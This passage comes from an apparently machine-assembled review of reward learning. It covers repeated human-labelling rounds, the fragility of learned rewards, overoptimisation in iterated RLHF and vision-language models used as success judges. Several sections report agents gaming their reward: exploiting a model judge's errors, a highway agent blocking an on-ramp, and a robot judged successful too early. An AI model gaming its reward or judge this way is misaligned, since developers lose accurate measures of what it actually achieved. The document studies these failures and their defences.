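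The T-shirt and shorts result took 600 verdicts over two rounds, while the tower experiment used 121,000 marked episodes. The robot policy had much more prior training and faced a narrower task, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Still, the T-shirt and shorts result shows that several hundred yes-or-no verdicts can improve an agent that already succeeds most of the time.

In box assembly, the success rate rose in both rounds, but successes per hour fell after the first, apparently because the robot had become slower. Speed after one round would therefore have been a misleading measure of the method. Amin and colleagues conclude that this longer task needed more data.

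The collar experiment is harder to interpret. The main text presents it as learning without any corrections, but the preprint's appendix lists 658 correction episodes among the data collected for it.

As in the Playhouse, the researchers pooled the data from all rounds and restarted both networks from their earlier, pre-trained versions each time, which they found helped prevent drift from round to round. In a later conference version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) also trained a T-shirt policy on demonstrations and corrections alone. It did worse than the policy trained with the robot's own attempts as well. Those attempts were evidently useful, though the policy trained without them also had less data.

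Pass-or-fail verdicts work less well when an agent rarely passes. A version of this method did much worse than pairwise preferences when Torne and colleagues had a simulated robot place two objects. Their own robots also went through repeated rounds, in which people compared new attempts and a reward model learned from all the choices so far.

### What the rounds cost people

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that, as well as verdicts, their system needs people to correct the robot and to reset the scene after each attempt. *Physical AI* observes that repeated collection has worked best where success is easy to detect. Early large-scale projects concentrated on grasping, because a robot can detect on its own whether it is holding something.

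In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two operators supervise twelve robots. One walks among them, resets scenes and calls for help when a robot gets into trouble, and the other takes over by remote control. A trained model divides the recordings into progress, idling, mistakes and recoveries, and keeps the useful parts for the next round, so nobody has to sort them.

The robots reached success rates of 80% to 95% on four tasks and made 1.7 to 4.2 times as many successful completions per hour as the starting policy. With the same amount of recovery data from the operators, adding the sorted recordings made the gain in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large. Most of the human effort therefore went into showing the robot how to recover, which requires more skill than saying whether it succeeded.

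### More labels, fresher labels or more training?

A second round changes several things together. The reward model has more labels, some of them describe newer behaviour, and the agent may train for longer. The main comparisons differ in how much of this they hold constant:

| Comparison | Labels | Behaviour labelled | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari: questions throughout or at the start | 5,500 or 5,000 choices | recent or early | same method |
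| Abramson and colleagues, towers: second or first round | 121,000 or 55,000 episodes | two policies or one | both restart from the cloned agent |
| Amin and colleagues, T-shirts and shorts: second or first round | 600 or 300 verdicts | two policies or one | both restart from the pre-trained model |

Only the first comparison isolates freshness, and its labels came from a program. In the other two, the number of labels roughly doubled as they became fresher. Restarting the networks rules out the simplest version of the third explanation, that the second agent continued the first one's training, but it doesn't guarantee that both agents had the same amount of training. Amin and colleagues report that the computing each round needed varied with the task and the size of the dataset, so a second round with more data may well have involved more training.

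New recordings can also help the agent without improving the reward model. The robot policies learn directly from the recorded actions, so a second round gives them more data from the situations they get into. In the Playhouse, new episodes could have given the agent new instructions to practise on with replayed setters, although the researchers don't specify whether they used them that way.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Value as Memory*, come closest on real robots to separating the effect of fresher data from the effect of more training. They compared frequent updates during data collection with updates in larger, delayed batches. The first version updated its policy on new experience eight times as often, and its success rate was 32.8 percentage points higher on average across three tasks, including folding laundry and assembling boxes. Both versions had the same number of training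 steps, so extra training can't explain the gap. However, the policy and the value function both received fresher data, so the result doesn't show which of them benefited or isolate the effect of fresh human verdicts.

One advantage of separate rounds over continuous updates is that all the outcomes in a round come from the same policy. *Mulligan* (2026) keeps the policy fixed during each operator-supervised round and retrains the robot on all its data between rounds. If the robot passes 270 of 300 episodes in a round, its success rate is 90%, with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, and the same verdicts can then be used for training. With continuous updates, the 300 verdicts would come from a mixture of better and worse policies. *Learning from Failure* (2026) also works in rounds and retrains its value model on all the data each time, so that the model fits the situations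 the current policy reaches.

The tower experiment would have needed two more agents to tell the explanations apart. One would train with a reward model that learned from 66,000 further episodes of the cloned agent, so that it had as many labels as the second-round agent but none on newer behaviour. The other would train for longer with the first reward model and no new labels. If the second-round agent beat both, the likely reason would be its labels on newer behaviour. The first of these agents alone would have required about 5,500 more hours of play, plus the time to label it. With a simulated judge, the same comparison takes only computing time.

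## Tests of reward-model quality with simulated judges

When people judge an agent, researchers can't check the learned reward against the true one, because nobody can write the true one down. Many researchers therefore use tasks with a known reward and replace the people with a program that computes its judgements from that reward, as Ibarz and colleagues did in most of their Atari runs. They can then score the resulting agents with the true reward. They can also rerun the experiment dozens of times, changing one thing at a time, which would be far too expensive with human labellers.

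### Judging a reward by the agents it trains

A learned reward can fit its training data by following the wrong rule. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) fitted networks directly to a known reward, which should be easier than learning from choices. In one small grid world, an agent earned 1 point for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The network appeared to have learned instead to give 0 if a goal block was visible after the move and 1 if none was. The two rules agree in normal play, because the agent hides the block when it reaches it. But when the researchers deleted the block from the image, the network gave a score close to 1, even though the agent had not reached a goal.

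In a new version of the grid with two goal blocks, agents trained on that reward still did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network gave a reward of about 0 when the agent reached a block and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. These values were wrong, but reaching a block still gave the highest reward.

The relearning test avoids this ambiguity by training a new agent from scratch on the frozen reward model and scoring that agent with the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues ran one such test. A failure matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward model, for example with a better learning algorithm or a larger network, but not to someone who needs only the original agent and can discard the reward model.

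### What a simulated judge leaves out

The simplest simulated judge always picks the clip with the higher total reward. *RIME* (2024) describes some standard variations, in which the judge treats near-ties as equal, skips pairs in which both clips are poor, gives more weight to the end of a clip, or reverses some answers at random. These imitate a few human habits, but each simulated judge still applies one fixed standard, whereas human judges may become stricter as the agent improves or interpret the instructions differently from one another.

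Simulated judges may also use a different criterion from people. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, cite evidence that human choices between short clips depend less on total reward than on regret, meaning how far the actions fell short of the best ones available. They still simulated choices from total reward because regret was too hard to compute in their environments.

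On tasks with a clear goal, the difference between scripted and human judges can be small. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two on simulated robots, and its method scored 78.6 on average with scripted choices and 75.5 with human ones. Most of the individual differences were within the variation between runs, but on one set of walking data the score fell from 108 to 91 with human choices. All of these tasks already had a formula for success, so they don't test how well a program could replace a person judging whether a cup is "near" them.

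### Better agents, worse rewards

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues ran the relearning test on HalfCheetah, the simulated robot that Christiano and colleagues had taught to run on one leg. The true reward was forward speed minus a penalty for effort. A simulated judge made 2,000 choices between 50-step clips, with errors that followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the reward model's assumptions about the judge were correct.

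Each run had 50 cycles of practice and labelling. The researchers varied only the amount of practice, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total (20,000 to 160,000 per cycle). They did ten runs at each amount and trained five new agents on each finished reward, with the same algorithm and settings as the original agents.

With more practice and the same number of labels, the original agents ran better but the new agents ran worse. A developer who looked only at the original agents would have chosen the setting that produced the least reusable reward.

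McKinney and colleagues suspect that the labels were concentrated on good behaviour. An agent that practises longer between rounds becomes competent sooner, so fewer of its labelled clips show it stumbling. In an example run with 8 million steps, most of the clips had a high true reward, while in one with 1 million they were spread over the whole range. A reward model trained on the concentrated labels may distinguish good running from slightly better running but guide an agent poorly from flailing to running. The original agent no longer needs that guidance, but a new agent does because it starts by flailing.

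This explanation fits the results but remains a hypothesis. The study did not test it directly by adding labels on clumsy behaviour to the 8-million-step runs and checking whether the new agents recovered. The effect also did not appear in a simple 10-by-10 grid, where new agents did no worse even though long practice eventually made the learned reward less similar to the true one. McKinney and colleagues suggest that agents in such a small world tend either to find the best policy or to fail completely, which leaves little room for gradual decline.

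Other relearning tests have had mixed results. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), new agents trained on ordinary frozen rewards for simulated walking did worse than the original agents, as well as them, or better, depending on the number of labels. New agents did well more consistently when the reward model had also learned how the environment responds to actions, about matching the original agents or doing better.

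### Averaging five networks

McKinney and colleagues also built a 20-by-20 grid, divided into an inner and an outer room by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so few labels covered the outer room, and a reward network could give outer squares high scores that no label supported.

With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. The researchers then averaged five networks, as Christiano and colleagues had done, and every new agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents' performance hardly changed, so the usual evaluation would have shown almost no benefit from the extra networks.

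Averaging can help because it shrinks the largest error, which is the one an agent tends to find. If each of about 200 outer squares has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, the largest error in a single network averages about 2.7 points. Averaging five networks with independent errors divides this by √5, to about 1.2 points. If staying inside is truly worth two points more than going outside, the agent will often go to the wrong room when it uses a single network, but rarely when it uses the average of five.

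Real networks that learn from the same judge don't make fully independent errors. If all five overrate a gripper that hides an object from the camera, their average will too. McKinney and colleagues report the benefit of averaging only for the grid, so it is uncertain whether five networks would also have helped the HalfCheetah agents.

### Four rounds with written answers

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what happens over repeated rounds of labelling in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their policies were language models that wrote answers to instructions. The models did not act in a simulated world, so their answers did not change what they saw next.

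The judge was a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Most of the reward models that learned from it had 70 million, and the policy had 410 million. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the judge chose the better one. A new reward model learned from these choices, and a policy then trained on its scores for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds. During training, they used both the learned reward model and the judge to score the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions.

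They were looking for overoptimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls. To measure how far training had moved a policy π from the base policy π₀, they used the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here x is an instruction and y an answer. A divergence of zero means that the two policies give every answer the same probability. In the first round, the judge's score fell sharply and became negative once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the base policy kept a positive score even at divergences that large.

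The gap between the learned score and the judge's score shrank from round to round but never disappeared. For most methods, the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Average scores showed only part of the remaining mismatch. Across the whole distribution of scores, the mismatch between the learned reward and the judge grew again in every round as the policy moved far from its starting point.

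The results depended heavily on which labels the reward model used and where the policy restarted:

| Labels used in round four | Policy starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| all four rounds, 4,000 choices | base policy | best overall |
| mixed sample, 1,000 choices | base policy | large gain over round one |
| latest round only, 1,000 choices | base policy | large gain, slightly below the mixed sample |
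| mixed sample, 1,000 choices | previous round's policy | worst overall |

The setting with only the latest labels helps to separate the effect of fresh labels from the effect of extra ones, which the tower experiment could not do. In every round, the reward model had 1,000 choices, and the policy restarted from the same point and trained for the same number of steps. The only difference was that the choices described newer behaviour, and the collapse disappeared. This is good evidence that fresh labels help by themselves, at least for text, though this setting had only four seeds.

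Pooling old and new labels helped further, but it also meant using four times as many labels. A mixed sample of normal size did only slightly better than the latest labels alone, so most of the advantage of pooling probably came from having more labels rather than from including old ones.

Policies that continued from the previous round's weights could not recover from earlier overoptimisation. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from a point between the old and new weights improved steadily, but the worst runs could not recover. Restarting from the base policy was the most robust choice, though it limits how far a policy can improve, because the policy has to relearn the previous round's gains each time.

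Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds, by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. With 70-million-parameter models, this was little better than using the newest model alone, but with 160 million parameters both methods came close to the results of pooling the labels. McKinney and colleagues' ensemble was different because its five networks all learned from samples of the same set of choices.

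### Starting from scratch or from a base policy

The reward learned for HalfCheetah became less useful to new agents as the original agent trained for longer, while the language models' reward became more accurate over successive rounds. This apparent conflict may be due to the new policies' different starting points. HalfCheetah's new agents began with random movements, which were unlike most of the labelled clips, while the language policies restarted from the model that had written the first round's answers. With labels pooled across rounds, the language reward model had examples from both early and later stages of the policy's training.

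The studies also varied different things. McKinney and colleagues changed the practice between rounds and kept the number of rounds and labels fixed, while Wolf and colleagues added rounds. Keeping old labels can't be the whole explanation, because the HalfCheetah reward models also kept theirs. The results seem to depend on whether the labels cover the behaviour the next agent will go through. A HalfCheetah agent that started half-competent might have done well with the same frozen reward, and a language model with random weights would probably have learned little from the fourth-round reward. Neither study ran these tests.

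The Playhouse tower experiment pooled its labels and restarted from cloned weights, so it resembles the more robust language-model setting. Its success shows that the second reward model could improve a cloned agent, but not that it could train an agent from scratch.

More rounds may not always help, even when the judge makes no mistakes. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy's outputs become the next reward model's training data. They prove that a policy that took this into account would maximise:

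$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \big\langle \bar{g},\, I(x,y) \big\rangle$$

The first term is the current learned reward. In the second, I is how the reward model's parameters would change if answer y appeared slightly more often in its data, and ḡ is the direction of parameter change that would raise the policy's average reward. An answer that the reward model scores too high would typically get a negative second term, because the judge's label would lower the score.

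Ordinary training leaves out the second term, so the policy keeps producing overrated answers for as long as they score well. Retraining the reward model should then correct those scores, but it may make the model worse if the model is too simple to represent the judge's standard. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiments with small networks, the collapse was most likely with such reward models. Adding an approximation of the missing term prevented it in those cases and in a language model with 1 billion parameters. Wolf and colleagues saw no such collapse when they restarted from the base policy, so the risk probably depends on the training set-up.

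If new labels are too expensive, researchers can reweight the old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to labelled answers that the current policy has become more likely to write. For example, an answer whose probability has risen from 5% to 20% would get a weight of four. The method kept improving language models where standard training stagnated. But reweighting can't help with behaviour that isn't in the labelled data, such as an exploit the agent has just found.

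### Labels on imagined behaviour

Another remedy is to look for a reward model's mistakes before an agent finds them. In ReQueST, a method that Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced, a network first learns to simulate the environment. The software then invents an episode τ for the judge to label:

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau)$$

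J measures how useful the episode would be as a question, p is its probability according to the learned simulator, and λ sets how realistic it must be. The software uses four versions of J in turn, to find episodes that several reward networks disagree about, episodes with very high predicted reward, episodes with very low predicted reward, and episodes unlike any labelled so far. The episodes with very high predicted reward are the most direct check for reward hacking, because they show the judge what an agent would aim for.

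Simulated judges labelled each step as good, unsafe or neutral. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. During training it started near the goal and almost never came near the trap, but in the test it started beside the trap. A reward model trained on ordinary practice recognised none of the unsafe states, and its agents failed 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model recognised all of them and the agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues designed the task to make ordinary practice uninformative, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about other tasks. ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game with the same starting conditions in training and testing, but there it worked best when the invented episodes had to be realistic.

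People can also label episodes generated by a simulator. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues asked contractors to explore a 3D arena without falling off the edge, and trained a simulator on 160 hours of their play. One contractor at a time then watched clips from the simulator and drew a curve showing how good each moment was, which took about ten hours in total. The resulting agent ate two of the arena's three apples on average. An agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but fell off more than 900 times while learning.

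An agent trained with good, unsafe and neutral labels instead of curves ate barely one apple, about as many as an agent that moved at random. Only about ten of the first 500 clips showed an apple disappearing, so the reward model had very few good moments to learn from. The curves rose as the agent approached an apple, which gave the reward model useful information even when the agent didn't eat one. The curve-trained agent also got a hand-written bonus for eating, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label type.

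ReQueST needs an accurate simulator to ask useful questions. If a simulated agent walks through a wall and reaches the goal sooner, a judge might prefer that episode and teach the reward model to favour the glitch. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose asking which of two clips is more physically plausible and using the answers to repair the simulator. In a 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 simulated answers raised the share of moves the simulator predicted correctly from 88% to 97%. A simulator trained only on such answers needed about a million of them to match or beat one trained on 1,000 recorded moves.

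### Repairing a written reward

Programmers can often write a reward that is roughly right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep such a reward and learn only a correction:

$$\hat{r} = r_{\text{written}} + g$$

One test environment simulates self-driving cars on a highway. The written reward was higher for a higher average speed, so the agent learned to block an on-ramp to keep other vehicles from joining. A simulated judge compares complete episodes of the current agent with episodes of a reference policy, such as one cloned from a few human drivers. The correction g is trained on the judge's choices, and a new agent is then trained on the corrected reward.

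A choice doesn't determine whether to raise the score of the better episode or lower that of the worse one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore add two penalties to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\overline{\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big]}_{\text{agree}} + \lambda_2\,\overline{\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big]}_{\text{disagree}}$$

The bars are averages. If the written reward already agrees with the judge about a pair, the first penalty discourages any change. If it disagrees, the second penalty discourages changes to the better episode, so the correction mostly lowers the score of the worse one. For blocked ramps, the correction mostly removes reward for blocking instead of adding reward for ordinary driving. Both penalties fade over time, in case the written reward was too low somewhere.

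The researchers tested the method on traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and a small gardening game, with three random seeds for each. After two repairs, its agents tied with the best alternative in traffic and did much better than every alternative in the other three environments. The alternatives included learning the whole reward from choices. Even with a random reference policy, the method matched or beat them.

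*Residual Reward Models* (2025) also adds a learned correction to an existing reward, in robot tasks. It compares this with training a reward network on demonstrations and then fine-tuning it on preferences. The fine-tuned network almost stopped changing when the training switched to preferences, and its agents' performance levelled off far below that of agents trained with a separate correction.

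Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also applied the relearning test to their repaired rewards. New agents reached nearly the best possible performance in the traffic, pandemic and insulin environments. One likely reason is that the written part of the reward still provides sensible guidance on clumsy behaviour that nobody has labelled. With much longer training, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic environments but eventually declined in the insulin environment. The researchers therefore recommend training a new agent for about as many steps as the agents used in the repair.

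## When a model takes over the judging

The second round of the Playhouse tower experiment needed human marks on another 66,000 episodes. A model that could judge each new agent about as well as a person would make most of that work unnecessary. Researchers usually start with a pretrained vision-language model. Some fine-tune it on human judgements to make a success detector, which predicts whether a person would judge an episode successful. Others leave the network unchanged, give it written instructions for judging, and use human judgements only to check its answers.

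### Half a million Playhouse verdicts

In 2023 Du and colleagues trained success detectors on 546,887 Playhouse episodes with human verdicts. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a DeepMind model with 3 billion parameters, updating the layers that process images but not the language layers. They cut each episode into short clips and gave Flamingo a question about each one, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" An episode passed if the answer was "yes" for any clip.

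They compared Flamingo with a detector that DeepMind had designed for the Playhouse. That detector looked at 32 frames from the whole episode. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50%.

| Test | Purpose-built detector | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen episodes | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| New agents, familiar tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
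| New agents, new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

People score only about 88% on this measure because raters disagree, so both detectors came close to human accuracy on familiar tasks. Flamingo scored 50% before it was fine-tuned on the verdicts, so its general knowledge of pictures and language was no help on its own.

Du and colleagues tested their detectors on new agents to find out whether a detector could stay in use as agents change. Both detectors scored higher on new agents than on unseen episodes, although the new agents' episodes may simply have been easier to judge. These results are good evidence that a detector can evaluate the next agent, but weaker evidence that it can train one, because Du and colleagues don't describe any of these agents as having trained on the detector's verdicts. In the Atari experiments, frozen reward models failed only after a new agent had trained against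 them. Du and colleagues ask for more work on false positives and false negatives before anyone uses such a detector as a reward.

The new tasks included hitting a candle with a pillow, although no training instruction had mentioned hitting. Given 100 successes and 100 failures, Flamingo would judge about 119 of the 200 correctly, compared with 176 for a person and 100 for random guessing. A project that added new kinds of request would therefore still have needed new labels.

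### Gears and camera angles

The same study trained detectors for a real robot arm that inserts and removes gears. With the usual camera, the purpose-built detectors were 97% to 99% accurate and Flamingo was 82% to 96% accurate. When the researchers switched to a camera behind the basket, three of the six purpose-built detectors fell to between 51% and 54%, while Flamingo lost at most eight percentage points on any task.

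A less accurate detector didn't clearly produce a worse policy. Du and colleagues cloned one policy from demonstrations approved by Flamingo and another from demonstrations approved by the purpose-built detector. On a hard version of inserting the large gear, Flamingo was 95% accurate and its policy succeeded in 30% of 100 attempts, while the purpose-built detector was 99% accurate and its policy succeeded in 33% of 100. With so few attempts, the difference has a standard error of almost seven points, so the test could have missed a real gap. Cloning also tolerates some detector errors, because a wrongly approved demonstration still shows a person trying to insert a gear.

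The judge's accuracy mattered more in reinforcement learning. In three simulated robot tasks, *RoboReward* found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy on held-out episodes and the success of the agents it trained. A judge trained to predict pass or fail produced much worse agents than one trained to predict progress on a scale from 1 to 5. The simulator's true pass-or-fail reward worked well, so the problem lay in predicting pass or fail. A likely reason is that misjudging a near miss changes the reward by one point on the five-point scale but by the full amount on a pass-or-fail scale.

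### SIMA 2 and the score out of 100

By December 2025, Google DeepMind was using its Gemini model to judge an agent that plays video games with a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes the agent, which was also built on Gemini. After its main training, the agent practised in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not trained on before. A separate Gemini model watched a video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, using written instructions that covered whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The team adjusted these instructions until the scores matched people's choices between pairs of episodes in a small dataset. A score of 50 or more counted as success.

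The agent then trained on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeated. At first the agent passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, which included picking up sticks and putting out a campfire. After repeated rounds it passed all of them, and its average score overtook that of experienced human players.

The same judge produced these scores and the training signal. If it overrated walking up to the campfire and stopping there, an agent that learned to do this would have scored higher without putting out any fires. The comparison with people has the same weakness, and a player who looks around before acting may also lose points for unnecessary actions. The team already had programs that check ASKA tasks by reading on-screen text, and had used them to test the original agent. Scores from those programs would be stronger evidence of improvement.

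In a second experiment, another Gemini model chose the practice tasks. The researchers then gave the trained agent instructions by hand and measured how far it got through the game's technology tree, the sequence of things a player can learn to make. It got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour. Whether it built a shelter doesn't depend on Gemini's opinion, so the practice must have taught it something useful. But this agent had trained differently from the one in the fixed-task experiment, and its progress doesn't show how often the judge was right.

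### How often judges agree with people

General-purpose models have become much better judges since Flamingo. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, tested several on videos of robots. GPT-6 Astra, given only four images of each attempt, reached a balanced accuracy of 93.3% on 268 attempts by one type of robot arm and 77.8% on 459 attempts from a wider mix of laboratories and robots. In January 2026, *RoboReward* had tested 22 models on 2,831 episodes and found none that did well across tasks. Chen's results suggest that newer models are still uneven.

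Chen also fine-tuned an open model on 52,598 robot episodes. Its accuracy rose from 88.1% to 95.2% on the familiar type of arm, but fell from 79.4% to 78.2% on laboratories absent from the robot training. Other models had labelled about a fifth of the training episodes, and Chen warns that those models may share the same mistakes. The appeal of such a detector is its low cost, which Chen puts at about 19 cents of computing per thousand verdicts.

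Similar judges assess computer-use agents, which operate software by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. In *EVIDENT* (2026), the main judge agreed with human labels on 91% of 126 episodes, while the judge in *OSCAR* (2026) agreed with people on 78 of 100 robot clips. Such figures are hard to compare because some episodes are much harder to judge than others. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 278 computer-use episodes that its own judging system had found uncertain. A human expert who judged them blind matched the final, carefully checked labels only 80.9% of the time. An agreement rate of 80% could therefore be as good as a person's on hard episodes but mediocre on easier ones.

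Hand-written and generated checking programs are also imperfect standards. In *SCALECUA* (2026), expert reviewers agreed with automatically generated programs on 82.5% of 160 episodes. Wan and colleagues looked at 71 cases in which a model judge and a benchmark's program gave opposite verdicts. A person who didn't know which verdict came from the model sided with the model in 48 of them.

A judge's accuracy also depends on how it receives the evidence. When *EVIDENT* first extracted the relevant details from the screenshots, the judge agreed with people 89% to 97% of the time, compared with 58% to 72% when it received the raw screenshots. Wan and colleagues gave a judge the screenshot that settled the question, then added others from the same episode. The share of the judge's passes that were correct fell from 56% to 45%, so the extra images made it too likely to approve.

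### The wrong kind of mistake

An overall agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge tends to pass failures or reject successes. The judge in *OSCAR* looked cautious, passing 10% of the failures and rejecting 34% of the successes. On its test set, which was half successes, about 87% of its passes would be correct. But if an agent just starting to learn a task succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts, the judge would pass 66 of the successes and 90 of the 900 failures. Only 42% of its passes would then be correct, so it would reward more failures than successes.

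In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judge models on OSWorld, a benchmark in which programs check whether an agent has completed tasks on a computer. When an untuned 72-billion-parameter model judged complete episodes, only 27% of the episodes it passed had succeeded. They then fine-tuned a model a tenth of that size on 860 evaluations written by GPT-4o, and 74% of the episodes it passed had succeeded.

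Both judges picked out the good and bad actions within an episode, much as Playhouse raters did. After training with the untuned judge, an agent's success rate in a code editor fell from 13.0% to 10.1% or 11.6%, depending on the method. With the fine-tuned judge, it rose to 23.2% and 34.8% under the same two methods, and a penalty for actions that led to failure raised the better result to 37.7%.

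Across five applications, the full system raised the success rate from 11.3% to 34.5%. OSWorld's programs measured this gain, so it is better evidence than SIMA 2's fixed-task scores. However, the tasks were fairly short, taking a human expert fewer than 20 steps, and progress levelled off after three rounds. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the judge limits how well their system can perform.

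A judge tuned on a small sample can agree with humans much less often on other cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted its instructions on 15 software repositories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, it matched only 51.9%. If its answers on the first 15 stayed the same, it matched the human labels on about 41% of the other 39. SIMA 2's judge could have a similar problem, since its developers also tuned it on a small set of human judgements.

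### When the agent exploits the judge

Replacing human judges with a model leaves the risk of overoptimisation in place and may increase it. A panel of people can outvote one member's mistake, but a single model may make the same mistake every time, which an agent can learn to exploit through reinforcement learning.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot nut-assembly task in which an untuned vision-language model judged whether the robot had succeeded. The model often reported success too early. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

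Wan and colleagues measured exploitation by judging every practice episode twice, once with the model judge that supplied the reward and once with OSWorld's program. They did this for their own judge, SeekJudge, and for two earlier ones, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. The table shows how much each pass rate rose over 75 training steps, averaged over three groups of tasks.

| Source of reward | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise in the program's pass rate |
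|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points |

A developer who saw only CUAJudge's verdicts would have thought the agent had improved greatly. Some of the gain that the program didn't confirm may be correct work it wrongly rejected, but the results on new tasks suggest otherwise. On those tasks, the program counted this agent as successful 25.1% of the time, compared with 30.2% for an agent trained on the program's own verdicts.

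SeekJudge did better. Its reward model adds an overall score for the episode to the average score of its steps. Across two base agents and three groups of tasks, agents trained with it succeeded on new tasks 3.3 percentage points more often than agents trained with OSWorld's programs, with a standard error of about 1.2. The programs also scored this test, so the advantage doesn't come from the reward model scoring agents that were trained with it. The agents trained with programs did better on the training tasks, which suggests they had learned to satisfy particular checks.

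The model reward depended partly on the programs, because Wan and colleagues had used about 1,000 program verdicts to convert the judge's ratings into a reward. When they repeated one experiment without those verdicts, the judge-trained agent still scored higher, at 36.5% against 30.4%. In the same group of tasks, training with a pass-or-fail version of the judge's reward gave 35.9%, slightly above the 33.6% from a continuous score. The disadvantage of one-bit rewards in *RoboReward* may therefore be specific to its robot tasks or its judge.

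### Keeping the judge up to date

One defence, as with human judges, is to retrain the reward model on what the agent now does. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate screens, describes WebRL, which does this using the agent's new episodes. Another system, ProRe, has a judge that sends requests to the live software to check what the agent has done, instead of relying on a recording. For a robot, the equivalent would be to look from another angle before deciding that the gripper is holding the object. Keeping judges reliable through long training is still an open problem, according to the survey.

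*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that improves the judge during training without new human labels. The method uses facts about the task that a programmer already knows. In a pole-balancing task, for example, a pole leaning 15 degrees left should get the same reward as one leaning 15 degrees right. Fine-tuning penalises the judge for scoring the two differently.

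In four simulated tasks, this brought the learned reward closer to the true one and helped the agents learn faster. Koussios and colleagues had first trained the judges partly on the true reward to make them moderately competent, so the results show that known symmetries can improve a decent judge, but not that they can improve a bad one. A judge can also satisfy a symmetry by making the same mistake in both symmetric cases.

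### The labels people still provide

Researchers now often use human judgements to define and test the judge, and a small number can be enough. Wan and colleagues tuned their judge's criteria on about 20 episodes that a person had scored in detail. Other models then produced the training labels for more than 10,000 tasks. To test the judge, people gave a verdict on each of 278 difficult episodes and labelled all 5,634 steps in them.

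Step labels matter because an agent can reach the correct final result and still cause damage along the way, such as breaking a lamp. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) raises this problem with computer-use benchmarks that check only the final state, and tests model judges against human labels for each step. Judging steps may be harder for models than judging whole episodes. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, a judge that graded whole episodes agreed well with people, while one that graded individual steps was more lenient and agreed less.

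For tasks that no program could easily check, the SIMA Team still collected five human ratings of every video.

People can't judge some recordings either. Chen had one person label 200 robot videos that users had shared online, and for 65 of them that person could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. The object may be out of view, or the video may stop too soon. Chen left these clips out of the accuracy figures, but a detector that has to answer yes or no during training would still give the robot a reward for them.
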